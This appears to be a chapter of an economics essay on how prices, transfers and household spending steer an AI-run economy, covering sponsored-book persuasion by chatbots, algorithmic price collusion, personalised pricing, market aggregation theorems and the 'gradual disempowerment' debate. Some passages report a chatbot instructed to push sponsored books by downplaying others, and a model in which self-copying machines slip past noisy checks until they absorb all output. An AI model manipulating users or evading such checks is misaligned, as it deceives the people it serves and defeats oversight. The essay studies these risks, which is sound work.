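Unlike a mistaken agent, persuasion can change what Ana wants. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers in rich countries create the wants they satisfy, largely through advertising. He called this the dependence effect. If he was right, producers can't justify their output by pointing to demand. When an advert makes Ben want to bet, his spending on bets mainly shows that the advert worked.

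Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion doesn't follow. Almost all wants beyond the most basic come from other people, he said. Nobody would want a particular novel if no one had written it, but that doesn't make the wish to read it unimportant. Hayek accepted that producers try to shape tastes, but argued that each is only one influence among many and that none can decide what people will want.

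Hayek's first point holds no matter who does the persuading. His second depends on how many sources of advice people have. Someone who asks one AI assistant about everything from books to medicine has far fewer, and whoever controls the assistant might have the kind of influence that Hayek thought no producer had.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far a chatbot can steer people's choices. They asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used a search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent chose one. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8 percent, with a chatbot that simply showed those books first, but it reached 61.2 percent when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Adding a warning and a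 "Sponsored" label lowered this to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no better on average than the others. The chatbot's success therefore can't have come from accurately reporting that they were better. The tactics most closely linked to success were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them.

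Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share fell by about 5 percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade and by 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people.

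That seems too generous. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of people preferred a dollar, so most can't have cared much about the book they chose. And 5 points is roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. But some people may have given up their book because the trick annoyed them, not because they thought any less of the book.

### Telling information from manipulation

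In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar model a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products. The user slowly learns from experience whether each one is good. Some products are "glossy", meaning that for a while they seem better than they are. With data from many similar users, the platform can learn which products are glossy, but the user can't.

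The platform does best by using its knowledge to offer good products if the gloss wears off quickly, because the user soon stops paying for bad ones. If the gloss lasts, the platform earns more by offering bad but glossy products, and the user ends up worse off than without the AI. A larger product range makes this worse by giving the platform more glossy products to choose from. The sales figures still show strong and steady demand for these bad products.

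To tell whether a sales pitch informed or manipulated people, we would need to know what they think of the product after its effect has worn off. Suppose Ana would pay 20 for a pair of goggles, and 35 after talking to a chatbot. A researcher could let her use them for a month, tell her who paid for the advice, and ask what she would pay to replace them. The researcher would also give the same goggles to similar people who never heard the pitch.

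If both Ana and the others would now pay about 33, the chatbot told her something true. If they would all pay 12, it misled her. If Ana would pay 33 but the others only 12, the pitch has given her a lasting taste that they lack, much as a good teacher might give her a taste for opera. The experiment can detect this change but can't show whether the change was good for her.

Even honest advice can lead people to make worse choices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an assistant with exact information about what each shopper wants, which shows her the two products that suit her best. A shopper who used to choose an excellent product over a poor one now sees the excellent product beside a fairly good one. The difference in price stands out more than the difference in quality, so she may switch to the cheaper one and lose more in quality than she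 saves in money. Her purchase then understates how much she values quality.

### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Suppose two pools compete for 100 swimmers a night, and each swim costs 4 to provide. If both charge 10, each gets 50 swimmers and earns 300. One night, the first pool's pricing algorithm lowers its price to 9, attracts all 100 swimmers and earns 500. The second pool's algorithm responds by cutting its price to 5, the first matches it, and each pool earns only 50 a night for the next three nights. Over the four nights, the first pool earns 650, but it would have earned 1,200 if it had kept its price at 10. After enough experiments like this, both algorithms may settle on 10, although nobody programmed them to collude.

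*An Economy of AI Agents* surveys experiments in which independent pricing algorithms, including some based on language models, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One explanation is that the algorithms stop trying new prices too soon, and forcing them to try more brings prices back down. German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

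Collusion limits what the pool operators can learn about demand. They know how many people will pay 10 for a swim, but not how many would come at 5, because they have stopped trying that price. The price is more misleading to everyone else. In a competitive market, a price of 10 would suggest that one more swim uses resources worth about 10. Here it uses resources worth only 4, but someone who would happily pay 8 stays at home.

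The harm to relative prices depends on how uneven the markups are. If every producer charged two and a half times its costs, a theatre ticket would still cost as many swims as under competition. Today, such a markup would also make goods expensive compared with free time, but that matters little once people no longer earn wages. The transfer would buy less, unless the government taxed the profits and paid them out again. In practice, markups would probably be uneven, because two pools can learn to avoid competing more easily than fifty theatres can. Swims would then seem scarcer than they are.

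Prices can also rise without collusion. In the model by Guo and colleagues, human shoppers sometimes pay too little attention to differences in quality, which holds prices down. AI agents give those differences full weight, so sellers can charge more. The higher prices may reflect what people want more accurately than the old ones, but a regulator who saw only the prices could easily mistake the increase for collusion.

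Competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly forbids agreements between firms, so it is poorly suited to algorithms that each learn independently to keep prices high. Lawmakers have made more progress where rivals use the same software. For example, a California law in force since January 2026 bars firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.

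### A different price for each buyer

An algorithm that can predict what each person would pay might charge everyone a different price. Suppose a town has only one pool, a swim costs 4 to provide, and three people would pay at most 12, 9 and 5 for one. If the pool must charge everyone the same, it does best at 9, where it sells two swims and earns a profit of 10. With personalised prices it can charge 12, 9 and 5, sell three swims and earn 14. This is an improvement, because the third person now gets a swim that is worth more to them than it costs to provide, but the pool keeps all the gains.

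The pool's owner also learns far more about customers than a single price would reveal, but everyone else learns less. A rival deciding whether to build a second pool can't look up what a swim costs, because there is no single price and the first pool's owner has good reason to keep each customer's price secret.

Personalised prices also give people a reason to hide what they want. When everyone pays the same price, Ana can show how much she likes swimming, because her purchases barely affect the price. With personalised prices she is in effect the only buyer in her market, so Hadfield and Koh's condition about large markets fails. She might skip a few swims to seem less keen, or have her agent book fewer for the same reason. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a related model, by Ichihashi and Smolin, in which an AI adviser biases its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down. This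 could save Ana money, but her purchases would then partly reflect bargaining tactics.

Today, one argument for charging people different prices is that poorer customers often pay less, as with student discounts. That argument is much weaker when everyone has the same income. The pool would charge Ana more mainly because she likes swimming more, so her transfer would buy less than her neighbour's.

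Current rules rely heavily on disclosure. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, and New York introduced a similar requirement in 2025. With disclosure, Ana learns that her price is personalised, but a rival pool doesn't learn what other people pay. A law requiring every producer to post a single price would restore that information, and so would a price-guided planner that charged everyone the same. In the one-pool town, though, a single price of 9 would again exclude the third swimmer.

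## How many people's spending becomes prices and output

Even when everyone pays the same posted price and buys what they really want, producers mostly see total purchases. How much each person's wants count in that total depends on how much money they have. The total can also hide things that people's separate purchases would show.

### Three people and two goods

Dina, Emil and Faye live in an economy with 100 units each of two goods, A and B. Everyone receives a transfer of 100. Whatever the prices, Dina spends 80 percent of her budget on A, Emil 50 percent and Faye 20 percent, and each spends the rest on B.

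Together they spend 80 + 50 + 20 = 150 on A. If A cost 1, they would want 150 units and sellers would run out, so the price rises to 1.50, where 150 buys exactly the 100 units there are. They also spend 150 on B, so B costs 1.50 too.

If Dina instead gets 240 and the other two get 30 each, the total is still 300 and nobody's tastes have changed. But spending on A is now 192 + 15 + 6 = 213, and spending on B is 87, so A costs 2.13 and B costs 0.87.

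| | Budgets of 100 each | Budgets of 240, 30 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of A and B | 1.50 and 1.50 | 2.13 and 0.87 |
| Dina's basket (A, B) | (53.3, 13.3) | (90.1, 55.2) |
| Emil's basket | (33.3, 33.3) | (7.0, 17.2) |
| Faye's basket | (13.3, 53.3) | (2.8, 27.6) |

In both cases the price of A is the total money in the economy, times the average share of their budgets that people spend on A, divided by the supply of A. The average counts each person in proportion to their budget. With equal budgets it is the plain average of 80, 50 and 20, which is 50 percent. When Dina has most of the money, it rises to 71 percent, much closer to her own share. Any large buyer that is not a household would also pull the average toward its own share. The size of the transfer doesn't matter here, only whether it is equal. If everyone received 200, both prices would double and everyone would buy the same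 baskets as before.

Equalizing budgets changes how much each person's tastes count, but not what a price measures. In both columns, the relative price is the rate at which each of the three would just be willing to swap a little B for a little A. That rate is one for one with equal budgets and about 2.4 units of B per unit of A with unequal budgets. Even Faye, who likes B best, would give up that much B for more A when budgets are unequal, because she has so little A.

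Neither set of prices shows how strongly anyone wants the goods. If Dina cared ten times as much about both goods, she would still split her budget 80 to 20, and no price would change.

### What happens when producers respond

So far the supply has been fixed. Suppose instead that producers have 300 units of energy, and that a unit of A takes 2 units of energy to make and a unit of B takes 1. Making 100 of each uses all the energy.

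With equal budgets, both goods then sell for 1.50, so producers receive 0.75 per unit of energy used for A and 1.50 per unit used for B. They therefore move energy from A to B, and each unit of A they give up frees enough energy for two units of B. As A becomes scarcer, its price rises, and the price of B falls.

| Output (A, B) | Price of A | Price of B | Revenue per unit of energy in A | Revenue per unit of energy in B |
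|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 90, 120 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 80, 140 | 1.88 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| 75, 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Output settles at 75 and 150 because nobody can gain by moving energy from there. Competition for the energy sets its price at 1 a unit, and the goods sell for exactly what they cost to make.

With budgets of 240, 30 and 30, energy moves the other way. At the starting output, energy earns 1.07 in A and 0.87 in B, so producers make more A, and output settles at 106.5 of A and 87 of B. The price of A is then 213 / 106.5 = 2, and the price of B is 87 / 87 = 1. Both prices are the same as before, but the economy makes 42 percent more A and 42 percent less B.

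When costs are constant, settled prices reflect what goods cost to make, while quantities and temporary profits reflect tastes. Suppose the three people have equal budgets again, and each shifts a tenth of their budget from B to A. They now spend 180 on A and 120 on B. Until producers adjust, A sells for 2.40 and B for 0.80, so each unit of A makes a profit of 0.40 and each unit of B a loss of 0.20. Producers respond by making 90 of A and 120 of B, and the prices return to 2 and 1. An observer who compared only the prices before the shift and long after it would miss the change in tastes.

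Anyone who knew the technology could therefore work out the settled prices without observing any purchases, but would not know whether to make 75 units of A or 106.5.

Around 1950, Paul Samuelson and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen proved a general version of this result, called the non-substitution theorem. It requires constant costs, processes that each make only one product, and a single scarce input that nobody can produce. With several scarce inputs, tastes do affect settled prices. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (2024) explains that supply alone cannot determine the inputs' relative values, because these also depend on what people buy.

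Suppose, for example, that each unit of A in the three-person economy also needs a plot of land, and that there are only 90 plots. With equal budgets, producers want to make only 75 units of A, so some land is idle and the prices of A and B are still 2 and 1. With unequal budgets, they would make 106.5 units of A if they had enough land, but they can make only 90. They use the remaining energy to make 120 units of B. The price of A is now 213 / 90 = 2.37, and the price of B is 87 / 120 = 0.73. About 1.45 of the price of A pays for energy, and the other 0.92 is land rent, which exists only because Dina is rich and likes A.

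If AI-run production makes most manufactured goods at roughly constant cost, their prices will mostly reflect that cost, so producers will have to watch sales to learn about tastes. Lasting changes in the prices of land and other things that machines can't make more of will be better evidence of what people want.

### The market as a maximisation problem

Without production, the three-person economy is a Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods. Flat transfers are closer to fixed budgets than wages are, because a wage usually depends on the price of what the worker helps make.

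In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed that the prices in such a market can come out of a single calculation, now called the Eisenberg-Gale programme. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) sets it out as follows. Let bᵢ be person i's budget and uᵢ the utility that person i gets from a basket. Choose everyone's baskets to

maximise b₁ ln u₁ + b₂ ln u₂ + … + bₙ ln uₙ,

without handing out more of any good than there is. Because of the logarithms (ln), what counts is the percentage by which each person's utility rises. A rise of 1 percent for Dina counts as much as a rise of 1 percent for Faye if their budgets are equal, and eight times as much if Dina has 240 and Faye 30.

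The problem contains no prices, but solving it yields them as the goods' shadow prices. Someone who always spends a share s of their budget b on A has the utility function u = xˢy¹⁻ˢ, where x is their amount of A and y their amount of B. Giving this person a little more A raises the total at a rate of bs / x. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for everyone, since otherwise moving some A to someone with a higher rate would raise the total. This common rate is the shadow price of A, p. So px = bs for each person, which is what they would spend on A at price p. Adding this up over the three people with equal budgets gives 100p = 150, so p = 1.50, as in the market.

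The same method works with production. If the only limit is the 300 units of energy, the shadow price of energy is 1, which again makes A worth 2 and B worth 1.

*Matching Markets* (2021) proves the general result for linear utilities, where each unit of a good adds the same amount to a person's utility however much they already have. The programme's solutions are exactly the market equilibria, and they all have the same prices. An authority with enough computing power could therefore find the prices without holding a market, but only if it already knew everyone's utility function.

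The programme also needs goods that people can divide finely, buyers too small to influence prices, and money that has no use except to buy these goods. The most doubtful assumption is that tastes are homothetic, which means that someone whose budget doubles buys twice as much of everything. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (2021) derives this scaling from the form of the utility functions. Real people don't behave like this; for example, they usually spend a smaller share of their money on food as they become richer.

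The programme is guaranteed to find a market equilibrium only when tastes are homothetic. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Rado Valuations* (2020) explains that in general it finds a Gale equilibrium, in which nobody spends more than their budget but some people may spend less.

### Whose wants count

When everyone in a market has the same budget, the result is what economists call a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, a well-known method of fair division. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) notes that, for simple tastes, this equilibrium always exists, has unique prices and leaves nobody envious, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's basket than their own. *Efficiency, Sequenceability and Deal-Optimality in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2018) traces the idea to the economist Jan Tinbergen in 1953.

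With budgets of 100 each, no one envies anyone else, because all the baskets cost the same. Faye could have bought Dina's basket but chose her own. She could also have bought a third of everything, so she does at least as well as she would under an equal split of the goods. With unequal budgets, Dina has more of both goods, and Faye would gladly swap with her.

In both cases, no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Economists call such an outcome efficient, and an outcome can be efficient however money is distributed. Absence of envy is a stronger requirement, but it compares only baskets. If Emil were ill, he might well want Faye's health even if he didn't want her basket.

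In 1960, Takashi Negishi proved a more general theorem about whose welfare a market serves. A competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, as Lang (2025) explains in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of consumption, which is how much a little more spending would add to their welfare. An extra unit of money usually adds less for a rich person, so rich people get higher weights. *Yquilibrium* (2023) derives the same weights with prices, instead of baskets, as the unknowns.

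Suppose each person's welfare is the logarithm of their utility in the Eisenberg-Gale programme. One more unit of money then adds 1/240 to Dina's welfare and 1/30 to Faye's, so their Negishi weights are 240 and 30. In the market outcome, Dina's welfare effectively counts eight times as much as Faye's.

With equal transfers, these weights would all be 100, but only because the example assumes that an extra unit of money adds equally to everyone's welfare. If everything mattered ten times as much to Faye, an extra unit of money would add ten times as much to her welfare, and her Negishi weight would fall to a tenth. The two changes cancel, so the market outcome stays the same. Equal transfers therefore give people equal purchasing power, but they weight people's welfare equally only if an extra unit of money matters equally to everyone.

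The choice of weights can have large effects. Lang uses a model of the world economy and climate to compare Negishi weights, which work like "one dollar, one vote", with weights that count everyone's welfare equally. The best single global carbon price in 2025 is about 15 percent higher with equal weights, mainly because Africa, which has the highest marginal damage from climate change and the fastest population growth, then counts for more. With equal weights and carbon prices that can be higher in rich regions than in poor ones, total emissions are 21 percent lower than under Negishi weights. The climate and the damage are the same in every case, so only the weights and the restriction on prices explain these differences.

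### When the total behaves like no one

Eisenberg proved in 1961 that a whole population shops like one sensible person when budgets are fixed and everyone's tastes are homothetic. For example, with equal budgets, Dina, Emil and Faye together buy exactly what one person with a budget of 300 would buy if they always spent half of it on A.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, give a simple rule for finding this imaginary person. For each real person k, let Eₖ(p) be the least money that buys one unit of utility at prices p, and let βₖ be the person's share of all the money. Then

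ln E(p) = β₁ ln E₁(p) + β₂ ln E₂(p) + … + βₙ ln Eₙ(p)

describes the imaginary person. With equal transfers every βₖ is 1/n, so everyone has the same influence on the result. But Michael Jerison showed in 1984 that when incomes are fixed, homothetic tastes are necessary for this as well as sufficient.

Two people with other tastes are enough to break it. Gus buys six bags of fruit before any bread, and Hana buys six loaves before any fruit. Each receives 12 a month. In January a loaf costs 1 and a bag of fruit 2, and in February the prices swap.

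| Basket (loaves, bags) | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Gus | (0, 6) | (3, 6) |
| Hana | (6, 3) | (6, 0) |
| Total | (6, 9) | (9, 6) |

Gus and Hana each choose consistently, because Gus could not have afforded his February basket in January, when it would have cost 15, and Hana could not have afforded her January basket in February. But together they spend 24 each month, when the other month's combined basket would have cost only 21. A single shopper who made these purchases would violate GARP, the consistency test for one person's choices. The pair also buy more bread after its price doubles, because cheaper fruit leaves Gus with money to spend on bread.

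In 1973 Hugo Sonnenschein asked whether sensible choices by individuals limit how total demand responds to prices. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu answered a year later that such choices impose almost no limits. If there are at least as many people as goods, total demand can respond to prices in nearly any way, as long as it changes smoothly, depends only on relative prices and is worth as much as what people have to sell. In their models, people get their incomes by selling things they own, so a farmer becomes richer when wheat becomes more expensive, and may eat more of it.

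A flat transfer removes this effect, but it need not make total demand better behaved. Chiappori and Ekeland (1999) proved this in *Aggregation and Market Demand*, after the question had been open for about 25 years. In their main theorem, everyone has a fixed income of 1, as with a flat transfer. The theorem covers any sufficiently smooth rule that assigns total purchases to prices and always spends exactly the available money. If there are at least as many people as goods, some set of sensible people would together follow that rule at all prices close to a given starting point. The same is true for any other given distribution of income.

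The theorem covers only prices near the starting point, because over a wider range some patterns would require people to buy negative amounts. It also shows only that a population could behave strangely, which is no reason to think that a real one does. *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 2002) cites work by Werner Hildenbrand showing that enough variation in people's consumption can make total demand well behaved. It is uncertain whether consumption would vary enough among people on equal incomes.

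A baker can work with strange totals. If the pair buy nine loaves at February's prices, nine is the right number to bake while those prices last. But strange totals can cause trouble when prices have to guide the economy through a change. Suppose there are 7.5 loaves and 7.5 bags of fruit, and Gus and Hana still have 12 each to spend. At a price of 1.60 for both goods, they buy everything. Now let bread rise to 1.80 and fruit fall to 1.40. Gus pays 8.40 for his six bags and buys two loaves with the rest. Hana buys her six loaves. Together they want eight loaves, which is more than there are, so the price of bread rises further. Fruit ends up almost free, and the market does not return to 1.60 until some other force intervenes.

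Flexible production can prevent this. If a loaf of bread and a bag of fruit take the same energy to make and competition keeps both prices at cost, both stay at 1.60 and producers make what people order. But if producers make more of whatever sells for the higher price, as in the energy example, they could move further from the balance of 7.5 each. With eight loaves and seven bags on sale, everything sells at about 1.76 per loaf and 1.41 per bag. Bread would then earn more per unit of energy, so producers would make even more of it.

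### What individual records add

Even well-behaved totals can hide important facts. If Dina and Faye had the same tastes as Emil, total purchases at every possible price would be the same as they are now, so no record of totals, however long, could distinguish the two populations.

The difference matters when output changes. With equal budgets, the move from 100 of each good to 75 of A and 150 of B raised the price of A from 1.50 to 2 and lowered the price of B from 1.50 to 1. If all three people were like Emil, each would gain the equivalent of 6 in extra income at the old prices. In fact, Emil gains 6, Faye, who buys mostly B, gains 31, and Dina loses 14. An authority that looked only at totals would report a modest benefit for everyone and miss Dina's loss.

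Total purchases can even leave it unclear whether people gain or lose overall. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give an example in which a tariff changes two prices. If everyone has the same tastes, the change is as bad as losing half their income. But the same total purchases could come from two people who each buy only one of the goods, in which case the gains exceed the losses. They also prove that treating the population as one person gives the lowest possible estimate of the total gain. In the energy example, this estimate is 18, while the true gain is 23.

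Full receipts would settle such questions, but less information about individuals can be enough. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, showed that the theory can be tested by an observer who knows market prices, the total supply of goods and each person's income. Chiappori and colleagues showed that if incomes vary separately, price responses are usually enough to work out each person's tastes. Their complete result does not cover homothetic tastes, but the three-person economy still illustrates the idea. If Dina receives an extra 10 and the others' incomes stay the same, total spending on A rises by 8. Someone who saw only her income and the market's response would know how she spends an extra unit of money.

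A flat transfer removes this source of evidence. When everyone's income rises by 10, spending on A rises by 15, which is consistent with many sets of tastes. Chiappori and colleagues prove a general version of this for economies with at least as many people as goods. If people share all resources equally and an observer sees only prices and total resources, almost any pattern of prices is possible. The loss may be small in practice, because in a large economy one person's income hardly affects prices anyway. It would matter more for large groups, such as nurses or miners, whose wages rise and fall together today.

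Purchase records, even anonymous ones, can replace the missing evidence. Maes and Malhotra (2024), in *Beyond the Mean*, show that the average and variance of people's purchases are enough to test whether those people choose consistently. The variance measures how widely purchases are spread around the average. Dina, Emil and Faye spend an average of 50 on A with a variance of 600, while three people like Emil would have the same average but a variance of zero.

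Few sellers could calculate such figures for whole baskets. The maker of A may know what each customer spends on A, but not what they gave up to buy it. A price-guided planner that ran all the shops would have each customer's complete receipts, and so might a company whose AI agents do most people's shopping.

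## When owners and AI systems outspend households

In the energy example, Dina, Emil and Faye were the only people with money, so all the energy went into goods for them. But the owners of the machines would also have money, and perhaps the machines would too. Household spending might then still steer the mix of consumer goods, even as a shrinking part of the economy served households.

### A fund with its own projects

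Suppose the three still spend 300 in total, half on A and half on B, and a fund spends 700 on energy for its own projects, such as space probes. The supply of energy is still 300 units, but buyers now spend 1,000 on it instead of 300, so its price rises from 1 to 3.33.

| | No fund | Fund spends 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of energy | 1 | 3.33 |
| Energy used for households | 300 | 90 |
| Prices of A and B | 2 and 1 | 6.67 and 3.33 |
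| Output of A and B | 75 and 150 | 22.5 and 45 |

A still costs twice as much as B, because both goods are made with energy alone. Households can still change the proportions of A and B as effectively as before. If each person shifts a tenth of their budget from B to A, output of A rises by 20 percent, to 27, and output of B falls by 20 percent, to 36. Without the fund, the same shift had the same percentage effects but redirected 30 units of energy instead of 9.

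The effect on households depends on how much energy goes to ends other than their own, not on machines' energy use in itself. The 2 units of energy in each A already include the energy used by the machines that make it.

Prices can also become a less reliable guide to the mix of goods people want if the fund bids for an input that only one of the goods requires. Suppose each unit of A also takes a plot of land, and the fund bids the rent of a plot up to 3.33 while energy stays at 3.33. A now costs 10, three times as much as B. An observer who saw only the prices might conclude that people had come to like A more, when the fund's demand for land had raised its price.

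A good can also go out of production. Suppose the factory for A uses 50 units of energy before it makes anything. Without the fund, the 150 that households spend on A pays for 150 units of energy, which is enough to run the factory and make 50 units of A. With the fund, the same 150 pays for only 45 units of energy, so the factory closes. People would still spend half their money on A if they could, but sales data no longer show this.

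### Will households be outspent?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that an automated economy is heading toward something like the fund. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so today's economy mostly serves people's wants. But consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and households lose their influence as buyers unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. Strikes, boycotts and the choice of a decent employer also lose their force.

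Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps thanks to a basic income, but direct a falling share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop supplying goods when too little money is spent on them, as with the factory for A.

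Whether the fund leaves households with less energy or only a smaller share of it depends on how much the supply grows. If the supply stays at 300 units, households end up with 30 percent of what they had. If it grows tenfold, their 30 percent share is 900 units, three times what they had before the fund arrived. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a jump of this kind, in which total consumption rises while households' share of it falls. Households gain only if the total grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks, which isn't guaranteed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario in which growth accelerates and AI captures all the gains.

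In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes posted on a forum, Tom Davidson finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. Davidson accepts that wages will disappear, but argues that humans will own the machines by default. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to people. Competition needn't change this, because an owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

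If AI systems do earn wages, Davidson expects them to have little left to spend. As long as an AI worker earns more than its computing power costs, running another copy is profitable, and the extra copies push the wage down to that cost. If wages stayed above that cost, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that both defences depend on the state. Owners keep their property only while the state enforces their rights to it, and taxes reach people only if the state passes them on. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another commenter pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but could not once AI runs production. Others doubted that AI wages would fall to running costs, because companies also face competition and some still earn more than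 they spend and grow. A machine could also avoid tax by passing off its own consumption as a business expense.

Davidson has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether AI systems will have more money than humans. AI systems can't hold property in their own name unless the law lets them, or lets people set up companies that have the same effect. Some lawyers would allow this in part. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a type of company called an "A-corp" and accepts that successful ones will accumulate resources. It relies on voters and regulators to prevent the worst outcomes.

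But Davidson notes that the "humans" in the post are a small fraction of humanity, and expects economic power to become much more concentrated. Dina, Emil and Faye get 90 units of energy whether the fund belongs to a billionaire or to an AI. Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which an "AI entity" owns all the capital, and note that this entity could equally represent a few owners who already consume almost as much as they want and reinvest the rest.

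The dispute over whether machines will own things therefore matters less to households than two other premises. One is that the state collects a large enough share of the machines' income and hands it out. The other, which Davidson states openly, is that AI systems do what their owners want.

### Machines that copy themselves

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how much depends on that second premise. In their model, consumption can fall to zero even though consumers own all the firms and all the electricity, people decide how much electricity each machine gets, and nobody has to outbid anyone.

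The supply of electricity is fixed. A machine uses electricity to produce output, which can be consumer goods or new machines, and then wears out. Its software contains a number h and makes the machine turn the first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumer goods. Each new machine gets a copy of this software, which people can't rewrite.

Suppose each machine gets enough electricity to produce 3 units. The best value of h is 1, because each machine then replaces itself and leaves 2 units for people. Now a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.1. Each makes 1.1 new machines and only 1.9 units of consumer goods. If they get the same electricity as the others, their numbers grow by 10 percent a generation while the number of other machines stays constant. If they start as one machine in a thousand, they are the majority after 73 generations. Machines with a still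 higher h can then displace them.

Whether the market stops this depends on what buyers can see. Ely and Szentes consider three cases.

- If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines that copy themselves too much can sell for nothing. A firm that owns one loses money by making worthless copies, so it buys less electricity and the copies stop spreading. The efficient outcome can then be stable.
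- If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing but machines.
- If buyers see a noisy measurement of how many copies a machine made, the result is the same as if they saw nothing, however small the noise.

The last result is the surprising one. Suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones, and buyers scrap all the copies from any machine whose reading is above 1.1, which no honest machine could produce. A machine that makes 1.05 copies has about a 12.5 percent chance of being caught, so on average only 0.92 of its copies survive, and its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies has only a 0.5 percent chance of being caught, so 1.005 survive and its line grows. In general, a machine that makes 1 + d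 copies survives the check with probability G(a − d), where a is the largest possible error and G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. Its line therefore grows if

(1 + d) G(a − d) > 1.

For small d, the gain from cheating is proportional to d. As d shrinks, the risk of being caught falls faster than the gain, because detection depends on errors at the edge of the range, which are very rare. A small enough cheat therefore always benefits the cheater.

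Once the economy produces only machines, the machines multiply until each has just enough electricity to replace itself. The prices of machines and electricity fall to zero. Consumers still own everything, but their property is worthless, so they cannot bid for the goods they want.

The proof shows where such an economy ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. If the largest error in the example is ten times smaller, the fastest growth that the formula guarantees falls from 0.5 percent a generation to 0.005 percent, which gives people far more time to notice. The proof also needs the largest errors to be vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1.01 copies would be caught 5 percent of the time, and cheating on that scale would no longer be worthwhile. The model also assumes that buyers trust any reading an honest machine could give, but once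 cheats were common, buyers would have good reason to pay less for machines with high readings. The strongest assumption is the ban on rewriting software, because firms patch software all the time.

The model is therefore weak evidence that machines will absorb everything, but much better evidence that human ownership is not enough to keep production serving people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a milder version, in which AI agents use part of output for their own purposes and leave less for consumption and investment. The result can be a sudden collapse, or a stable outcome in which output grows fast enough to cover the agents' costs and a large rise in human consumption.

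### Who sets the transfer

If the machines do work for their owners, households' share of the economy depends mainly on the size of the transfer. Suppose the fund owns all the energy and so receives the 1,000 that buyers spend on it. A tax of 30 percent then pays for three transfers of 100 and leaves the fund 700 to spend. If the government raises the tax to 50 percent, households and the fund each have 500 to spend. Households then get 150 units of energy instead of 90, and output for them rises to 37.5 of A and 75 of B.

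Yet no price changes. Total spending on energy is still 1,000, so energy still costs 3.33, A 6.67 and B 3.33. Someone looking at these prices couldn't tell whether the tax was 30 percent or 50 percent, let alone which rate people would prefer. Sales figures would show the difference, but only because they record a decision the government had already made. Ana can use her transfer to show that she prefers the theatre to four swims, but she can't use it to buy a larger transfer.

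So a legislature, a ruler, or whoever controls the machines has to choose the amount. A price-guided planner would face a version of the same choice, because it would have to decide how much energy to keep for its own projects before letting consumers direct the rest.

Economic theory can inform the choice but not settle it. In the model with the AI entity, Korinek and Lockwood assume that people consume exactly what the government collects by taxing the entity's capital. A higher tax lets people consume more now but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. The best tax rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or what its goals are.

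The best tax rate depends heavily on the assumptions. If people are less willing to accept lean years now for plenty later, and capital returns 20 percent a year, the best rate is about 11 percent. Consumption then starts 2.6 times as high as under the 4 percent tax but grows by about 7 percent a year instead of 15, so after 14 years it is lower than it would be under the 4 percent tax. Purchases of bread and fruit don't show which path people would choose. Savings would provide some evidence if people could save part of their transfer, but they show how a person would spread their own money over time, not how much of the machines' income they should get.

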